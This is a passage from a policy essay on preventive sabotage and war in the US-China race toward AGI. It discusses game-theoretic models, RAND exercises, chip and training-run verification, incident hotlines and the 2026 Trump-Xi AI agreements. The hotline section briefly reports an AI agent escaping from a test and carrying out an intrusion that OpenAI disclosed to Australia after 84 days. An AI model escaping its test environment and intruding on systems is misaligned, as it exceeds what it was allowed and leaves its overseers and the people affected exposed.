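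Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not building anything, because an attack that is likely to work is worth trying on weaker evidence. The threshold rule also implies this. They illustrate their argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's 2016 article, "A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War", adds uncertainty about timing. In their model, one state works on a nuclear weapon while its rival gets imperfect information about that state's efforts and progress. The rival can wait while it believes the weapon is a long way off, and it has most reason to attack when it believes success is close. It may therefore attack a programme that was failing, or be surprised by one it thought it still had time to watch, as Washington was in 1964.

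An AI programme would be partly visible. A can see B build a very large computing site, and a threat might deter B from building it. But such sites have ordinary uses, so a computing site is weaker evidence of a bid for dominance than an enrichment plant inside a mountain is of a bid for a bomb. A could therefore see that B had invested heavily and still face the problem Debs and Monteiro describe.

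### RAND's framework for preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this body of theory to AGI. They deliberately asked a political question rather than a technical one, namely what would happen to international stability if rapid progress continued. RAND published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four main variables. They fit the threshold rule quite well:

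| Variable | Part of the rule | An attack is more likely if leaders believe that | An attack is less likely if leaders believe that |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | *D* | AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage | AI will spread slowly, leaving time to catch up |
| How well preventive action would work | *e* | The rival depends on a few vulnerable sites | The rival has dispersed, hardened or duplicated its sites |
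| What preventive action would cost | *c* | They can avoid a general war | A strike would probably lead to one |
| How inevitable conflict with the rival seems | *D* | The rival will attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | They could live with a stronger rival |

Between the United States and China, the attacker's potential losses are the clearest of the four factors, because both countries have nuclear weapons. It is doubtful that an attack would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Destroying one unusually important site would be easier, but A would need to know which site that was.

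Analysts disagree about how large the expected shift in power would be. Fearon, whose theory explains why such a shift could cause war, doubts that AGI would produce one large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. In a chapter for Perry World House, he argues that no one could realistically test a plan to disarm a nuclear rival before using it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, replies in effect that this may not matter, because leaders act on what they believe. A state could still attack if it wrongly thought its rival would soon be able to disarm it.

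*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack* concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to the passage Clark quotes, war is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark points out that people who advise governments about AI may make leaders more willing to attack if they persuade them that the technology will be immensely powerful. Keeping leaders ignorant would hardly be safer, since they might then learn about a rival's progress during a crisis.

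### The leader as attacker

MAIM's supporters usually imagine a lagging state sabotaging the leading one. Burdette and Demelash think preventive war is relatively more likely in the opposite case, where a state that already has AGI attacks to preserve its monopoly.

The threshold rule suggests why. A state with AGI might have better cyber weapons and better defences against retaliation, which would lower the cost of an attack and make it more likely to work. If *D* were 100 for both states, a leader with a cost of 5 and an 80% chance of success would have a threshold of about 6%, while a weaker state with a cost of 20 and a 40% chance would have a threshold of 50%. The leader would probably fear its rival's AGI less, because losing its own monopoly is not as bad as facing a rival's. But even if *D* were only 30 for the leader, its threshold would be about 21%, still well below the weaker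 state's.

The leader would also have seen what AGI could do, so it would not have to guess whether a follower's version would be dangerous. If this is right, the most dangerous intelligence failure might be the leader wrongly believing that a follower was close to catching up. A follower that wanted to avoid attack would then have good reason not to exaggerate its progress.

### A game in which both sides choose sabotage

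*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the same rivalry. Its first model is a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

The table shows how this can happen. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative and come from a paper, *Against racing to AGI*, which uses them for the decision whether to race, while here they apply to the decision whether to sabotage. Only the ranking of each side's payoffs matters, and it is the same in every prisoner's dilemma.

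| | B cooperates | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A sabotages** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If B sabotages, A gets 2 from sabotage and nothing from cooperation. Sabotage is better for A in both cases, and B reasons in the same way, so they get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Better intelligence about B's choice would not change A's decision, because A would choose sabotage whatever B does.

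This result depends on the assumption that a state gains by sabotaging a rival that has left it alone. That might be true if sabotage required few resources, the victim could not retaliate, and the saboteur valued its lead over the rival more than the benefits of the rival's technology. Suppose instead that B would trace A's sabotage and retaliate, reducing A's payoff from 4 to 2.5, and that A would do the same to B. A now does better by cooperating if B cooperates. Mutual restraint is therefore a possible outcome, although mutual sabotage remains possible because neither side wants to be the only one to hold back.

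Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. Information about the rival becomes valuable again because, with these numbers, A should cooperate only if it is more than 80% sure that B will too. An intelligence service might provoke sabotage, but it might also prevent it if it could establish B's restraint with that much confidence.

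Root's later models add complications, including "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes the competition worse. Repeated play can often sustain cooperation because players can punish anyone who breaks it, but that threat is weak if one player might make a breakthrough that puts it beyond punishment. In the final version, Root includes dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control, and finds that they could make cooperation worthwhile.

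*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also from RAND, models two countries choosing whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risk. They tend to accelerate if being first is worth more than the added risk. Cooperation becomes more stable if the risk is greater, though they may still accelerate.

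Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two countries will get AGI and that both have the same information and view of the risks. These assumptions make the game easier to solve, but they remove the uncertainty that A's leaders face. The model can explain why two well-informed states might race, but not why one would attack a harmless data centre.

### What exercises show

In tabletop exercises, people play leaders who do not know the payoffs. Predd and colleagues ran RAND's "Two Moonshots" scenario six times. It began with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Participants then learned that a leading American AI company claimed to have crossed a performance threshold for AGI and wanted government support.

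The participants' advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did were more willing to consider options that could destabilise relations with China and wanted to move faster than the government's usual procedures allow. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were prepared to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Everyone had the same intelligence reports, so the disagreement was mainly about *D*.

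Participants also had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether an AGI breakthrough would bring a lasting advantage. That ability would be valuable, but participants needed an answer within months to a question that economists and strategists have not settled in years. Combining the two recommendations is also risky, because a government that bypasses its normal procedures excludes some of the people who might notice that a report is wrong.

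Rich Girven describes the purpose of the exercises as preparing officials. They were not meant to predict how a real crisis would unfold. He reports that RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. Each session lasted two hours, which implies an average of about 13 participants. A session that short can reveal what people disagree about, but it can hardly test how they would behave after weeks of pressure, leaks and contradictory reports. The participants also knew that nobody would die if they were wrong. Six groups making different choices in one scenario cannot show how often a real government would choose force.

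In the two games Abecassis describes for MIRI, "Superintelligence Rising" and "AI 2027", covert sabotage only slowed AI development, and Abecassis had not seen even unrestricted cyberwarfare or physical strikes halt it. If that were true in reality, *e* would be close to zero for any action meant to end the threat, and A could justify attacking only if it had a good use for the delay. But the games are better evidence that players will keep sabotaging each other with little result than that sabotage cannot work, because the designers decide how effective sabotage is.

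### The ambiguous years before AGI

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in a chapter of the Perry World House collection that a slow approach to AGI could be more dangerous than a fast one, although most people who fear a preventive attack would like AI progress to be slower. Kreps calls the years before AGI arrives the "pre-AGI zone", when states know that something important is coming but not how far their rivals have got, what those rivals intend, or what would provoke them.

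The argument builds on the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself may frighten others into arming themselves. The political scientist Robert Jervis showed that the dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Kreps compares the pre-AGI zone to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were still learning to live with nuclear weapons and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps thinks misunderstanding is more likely with AI because AI is harder to observe than missiles.

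Kreps expects the danger to ease once AGI exists. Rival governments could use it to predict how others would react to a blockade or sanctions, and they would be less likely to misread each other if their systems gave similar forecasts. Kreps recognises that such systems might invent answers or reinforce their users' mistakes, but expects invented answers to become rarer. A rare one could still do serious damage. In 2026, a chatbot error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

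Part of the case for speed is that shortening the ambiguous period can reduce the total risk of a mistaken attack, even if each year becomes more dangerous. Suppose the period lasts 20 years, within Kreps's estimate of 15 to 30, and the chance of a mistaken attack is 2% each year. The chance of at least one such attack is then about 33%. If a race shortened the period to three years, the total risk would be lower as long as the yearly risk stayed below about 13%, roughly six times the original rate.

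But research on preventive war suggests that the yearly risk would rise sharply. Powell's argument implies that a rising state cannot compensate its rival for a fast shift in power, and RAND's framework treats rapid change as one of the conditions that make an attack most likely. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, adds that competition already leads AI companies to take less care over safety and security. A longer period would also give A more time to check its evidence before acting.

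Kreps assumes that governments can see enough of each other's progress, through published tests and estimates of computing power, to keep their expectations realistic. Much of the argument depends on this assumption, but such visibility would also make a slow approach less ambiguous. Without it, a race would bring the power shift sooner without making it easier to understand. Kreps is persuasive about the danger of ambiguity, but openness seems a better remedy than speed. The estimate of 15 to 30 years also looks long given the acceleration METR found at Anthropic in 2026, so governments may get a short and ambiguous period whatever they prefer.

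### When only missiles would work

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if B made its sites resistant to hackers and disloyal staff, A would be left with only the threat of missile strikes.

Suppose covert sabotage costs A 10 and has a 50% chance of success, while a missile strike costs 40, including the risk of war, and has an 80% chance. If *D* is 100, A needs to be 20% sure of the threat to justify sabotage and 50% sure to justify a strike. If better security cuts the chance that sabotage will work to 10%, A can no longer justify sabotage even when it is certain of the threat, and the strike is the only option it can still justify.

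| A's estimate of the threat | If sabotage can work | If only a strike can work |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 30% | Sabotage | Do nothing |
| 60% | Sabotage | Strike |

When A's analysts are 30% confident, B's better security prevents an attack, including one on a harmless site. At 60%, it leads A to attack openly instead of covertly, and B would find an open attack very hard to ignore. Which effect matters more depends on how often A's analysts are that confident and how large A's leaders think *D* is. If the leaders put *D* at 400, a strike is worthwhile at 12.5% confidence, and better security protects B much less from a frightened rival.

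A would also lose the chance to give the limited warnings that MAIM relies on. It would have to use diplomatic threats instead, and B might not believe them until A launched a missile.

The period while B is strengthening its sites could be more dangerous than the time before or after. A's leaders may think they have to sabotage the sites now or lose the chance, which makes waiting for better evidence look riskier. Israel's leaders reasoned this way about the Fordow enrichment plant, which Iran had built inside a mountain. In 2012 Ehud Barak, the Israeli defence minister, warned that Iran's programme was approaching a "zone of immunity" in which an Israeli attack could no longer stop it.

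Israel did not attack Fordow then. In June 2025, during a war between Israel and Iran, American aircraft bombed the plant with some of the heaviest conventional bombs in existence. Israel had no such bombs, so the decision to attack a plant inside a mountain had fallen to the United States. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but China could. An American president who could no longer use covert sabotage would therefore need much stronger evidence before choosing to strike China, and would have more to lose if the evidence was wrong.

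## Inspection, notification and resilience

State A would have to guess less if State B helped it. The two governments could inspect each other's data centres, check where chips are and how they are being used, announce large training runs, warn each other of accidents, and investigate suspected attacks together. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each measure would help A answer its three questions.

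| Measure | What is B building? | Who was behind a hostile act? | Is the evidence strong enough to act on? | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared sites | A lot, at those sites | Hardly at all | A lot, because A relies less on spies | Yes |
| Chip location checks | Somewhat, for quantity but not purpose | Hardly at all | A little | Not securely |
| Checks on how chips are used | Most of all | Hardly at all | A lot | Partly |
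| Notice of large training runs | Somewhat, especially on timing | Hardly at all | Somewhat, because an unannounced run would be a breach | Yes, though checking the notices is harder |
| A hotline for AI incidents | A little | A lot for accidents, little for sabotage | Somewhat, because it gives A time to check | Yes |
| Joint or independent investigation | Hardly at all | A lot, if both sides open their records | A lot, because other states may believe the result | Case by case |

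### Counting and locating chips

Inspection is the simplest measure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. They think this could start immediately if governments agreed, whereas most of the methods they studied need years of research. Analysts inferred a wide range for the number of chips at the Horinger campus from photographs. An inspector could count them, but the count would not show what the chips were for.

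Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. The delay in each reply would limit how far the chip could be from the server. If a chip answered within 10 milliseconds, it could be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways and cannot go faster than light. That is precise enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in Inner Mongolia without an on-site inspection.

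The weak point is the secret key that each chip uses to prove its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer from the declared address while the chip worked elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips first need better protection against tampering. Existing chips would need a second processor beside them.

### Checking what the chips do

To learn a site's purpose, A would need to know what its chips had been doing. The operator could keep a register of every job. Inspectors would rerun a sample of them in a data centre both sides trusted, then work out whether the chips' unexplained time was long enough to hide a forbidden training run.

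A forbidden training run might be short enough for inspectors to miss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what it estimates DeepSeek used for R1. An H100 chip typically performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in training, so a site with 100,000 of them would reach the limit in about seven hours, or 1% of a month. Inspectors who had accounted for 98% of the site's time could still miss a forbidden run. If the limit were a thousand times higher, a forbidden run would take the site more than nine months and would be much harder to hide, but the inspected state could legally train far more powerful models.

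Scher and Thiergart consider a cruder check especially promising, in which inspectors would restrict the data links between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, which requires little outside traffic, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. The check would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to B's code. But an AI system doing research also spends much of its time producing text, so inspectors could not use this check to tell a shopping assistant from an automated researcher.

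The most ambitious idea is a tamper-proof processor that compares a chip's memory with the declared job and reports only whether they match. A could also test B's models inside a sealed computing environment that hides the model from A and the tests from B. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough for this against a determined state, and that the tests are still immature.

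### Notice of large training runs

A more modest agreement would let both sides continue but require them to disclose their work. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines the United States and China declaring every training run above a certain size. A jointly run office would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when the two did not match.

Notice would help A with timing. A could also infer more from secrecy, because an unannounced training run, which is now normal commercial behaviour, would breach the agreement. Daley points out that the bargain appeals only to states that do not expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that did expect this would give up the advantage of surprise.

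A notice also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

### Hotlines and investigations

A hotline would be most useful when an AI agent had escaped from a test. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about its agent's intrusion, and two rivals could do each other a lot of damage in that time. A warning is most convincing if it comes before the victim has noticed anything, since a saboteur would have little reason to draw attention to its own work. After an accusation, a guilty state would also say it was an accident, so A would want to see the agent's records.

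A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. An AI hotline would also need technical staff at both ends and an agreed list of incidents that each side must report.

A state that suspects sabotage could invite outsiders to investigate. After the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in 2010, killing 46 sailors, South Korea brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. In under two months, they concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship, based partly on torpedo parts recovered from the seabed. North Korea denied this, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming a culprit. The inquiry strengthened South Korea's case among friendly states but did not persuade the governments it most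 needed to convince.

An investigation into A's failed training run would be harder. A would have to show outsiders its code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets, and B might have to give them access to computers that its intelligence services use. Experts from states that neither side distrusted could examine the evidence from both sides and publish only their conclusion. No standing body does this for AI, though governments could appoint a panel for a particular case.

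RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues in the Perry World House collection that better attribution is plainly desirable because, unlike many military preparations, it does not threaten the rival. In Baliga and colleagues' model, however, some improvements in detection can weaken deterrence.

### Detecting violations without disclosing secrets

B would object to inspectors mainly because they might learn too much. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, think this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look alike, so inspectors would need deep access to tell them apart. AI is also becoming part of both the economy and the armed forces, so deep access would expose much more than violations.

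Nuclear power does not have the second problem, because an IAEA inspector in a reactor hall learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. But an inspector who examined B's models might learn its algorithms, its training data and how its forces planned to use the models. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

Daley adds that solving one part of the problem can worsen another. For example, B might give A a log of power use at B's site so that A can check whether the chips there are training a model. With better software, A might use the same log to estimate the model's size or work out when B made a breakthrough. B would then want to share less, and A's politicians would complain that the remaining evidence proved too little.

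Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI easier to recognise. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware or use isolated networks. They cite long-range missiles and space rockets as an example. The superpowers deployed both in much the same way in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos while the space rockets still stood above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart.

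This could work for drones and missiles, but it would help much less with a bid for superintelligence. The most worrying research would probably take place in a commercial laboratory, on ordinary chips, before anyone had given it a military use. A watermark also identifies only the systems whose owners apply it. The cryptographic discoveries that American companies withheld in 2026 are evidence against Vaynman and Volpe's assumption that commercial developers will make their breakthroughs fairly visible.

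Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe that technology can reveal a violation without exposing the secrets around it. Their disagreement is partly about whether devices such as the tamper-proof processor will work against a state that wants to defeat them. Until someone has built these devices and tested them against attack, Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism seems the safer basis for policy. Even the draft treaty's drafters list leaked secrets among its risks.

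### Why it is hard to prove that nothing is hidden

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Daley observes that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than a scientific finding. The two governments also disagreed on other issues, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

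A's inspectors need to visit only one building to confirm what B has declared, but to confirm that B has no secret project, they would have to rule out every other place it could be. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B has a secret project at one of 1,000 known computing sites. If inspectors search 300 of them at random and find nothing, the chance falls only to 15%. If a secret project is just as likely to be at a site A doesn't know about as at a known one, the chance would still be 11% after inspectors had searched all 1,000 and found nothing.

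Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq worked on a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. A state that wants to be believed can show inspectors more, as South Africa did after dismantling its nuclear weapons. It opened its old production records to inspectors, who compared them with the uranium it still had and found no sign that any was missing.

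The equivalent for AI would be accounting for chips, which Scher and Thiergart consider more reliable than searching for hidden buildings. But a small error in the total could conceal a large site. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is right. If inspectors could not account for 5% of them, the missing chips would be enough to fill B's building.

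The draft treaty would make hiding harder by banning groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. It would supplement the chip count with surprise inspections, interviews and whistleblowers. People may be the best source of evidence, because a scientist who knows about a secret project can reveal it without inspectors having to search elsewhere.

### The circularity objection

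*Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to bring about such openness, but Abecassis calls this circular, because A needs inspections to know when its threat applies. If A cannot tell which projects are dangerous, B may expect a dangerous project to escape sabotage or a harmless one to suffer it, and in either case B has little reason to allow inspections.

MAIM's defenders can reply that A starts with some information. *Superintelligence Strategy* says inspections would mean that states "need not rely on espionage alone", which implies that they would rely on it at first. A could use what its spies learned to justify a small response, such as a private question about one building, and learn more from B's answer. MIRI's essay concedes that gradual escalation may also help a state show that it is serious.

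A refused inspection should raise A's suspicion only if B would open innocent sites more often than secret ones. Suppose A has used satellites and spies to estimate a 30% chance that B's building is a secret site, and asks to visit. If B would open 60% of its innocent sites but only 10% of its secret ones, a refusal raises A's estimate to 49%. If B would also open only 10% of its innocent sites, because it wants to protect trade secrets, a refusal leaves the estimate at 30%.

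So the process can start, but it works much better once inspections are fairly common. Early sabotage would be a bad way to make them common, because B would learn to hide its sites from the inspectors it was supposed to invite in. The reply is weakest on automated research, which a spy might not recognise.

A could avoid much of the circle by offering to open one of its own sites for each one that B opened, because A would not need to know in advance which of B's projects was dangerous. Abecassis warns that openness obtained by threats would need especially careful checking. B might be less tempted to stage a visit if it risked losing access to A's sites.

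### Needing less certainty

Another approach is to make the three judgements matter less. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, would have the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

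The threshold rule for preventive action shows why resilience could help. In the first example, A needed to be more than 20% sure of a threat that could do 100 units of harm. If A's preparations cut the possible harm to 40, the threshold rises to 50%, and a 30% suspicion no longer justifies an attack. Resilience would also discourage B. If it halved the chance that B's sabotage would work, B would need to be twice as sure of its own suspicions before acting.

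Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposing that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would also keep up in AI, invest in intelligence (including the ability to attribute attacks), and prepare the whole society for AI-related dangers, from cyberattacks on infrastructure to engineered diseases. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because it would have each side constantly ready to strike first.

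A promise of restraint is hard to verify because a hacker who is only spying looks much like one preparing for sabotage. Mueller notes that reputations change slowly and that rivals tend to believe actions over words. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, since a frightened rival is more likely to attack. AI companies, however, have good commercial reasons to exaggerate it.

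Some resilience measures conflict with reassurance. Mazarr's list includes hiding and dispersing AI sites, which would make it harder for B to see that A's work was harmless. Backup copies of models, spare power supplies and better-protected hospitals don't have this drawback, so they are sensible whatever one thinks of MAIM.

The larger weakness is that Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment at which one state could dominate the rest. If he is right, resilience is a much safer policy than threats. If progress is very fast, defences may not keep up, and spare equipment would not protect a state from a superintelligence that its owner could not control. But fast progress would also leave less time to identify the right target for sabotage, so it does not make the case for MAIM much stronger.

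### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their last official AI dialogue under President Biden in May 2024. Xiao (2026) complains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years passed before the next. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks, and China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026) considered this a significant result. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (Asia Society) noted that Washington had not issued a formal statement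 to match Beijing's.

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides scheduled another meeting for November and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

The technology's name also caused some confusion. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and the American one refers to "SI incidents" where the Chinese one has "AI incidents". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general rather than in the strategists' narrower sense, and the officials who decide which incidents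 to report would need to know which sense was meant.

On 10 November Bessent said the next talks would cover the sharing of testing methods and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could help each side interpret the other's published results, but not test the other's secret models. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

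Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Neither side can easily check from outside whether the other is keeping to the new agreement.

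AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The announced agreements do not cover inspections, chip locations or notice of training runs. If the incident channel works, it should help the two governments recognise accidents, but each will still have to assess the other's AI programme mostly on its own. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.
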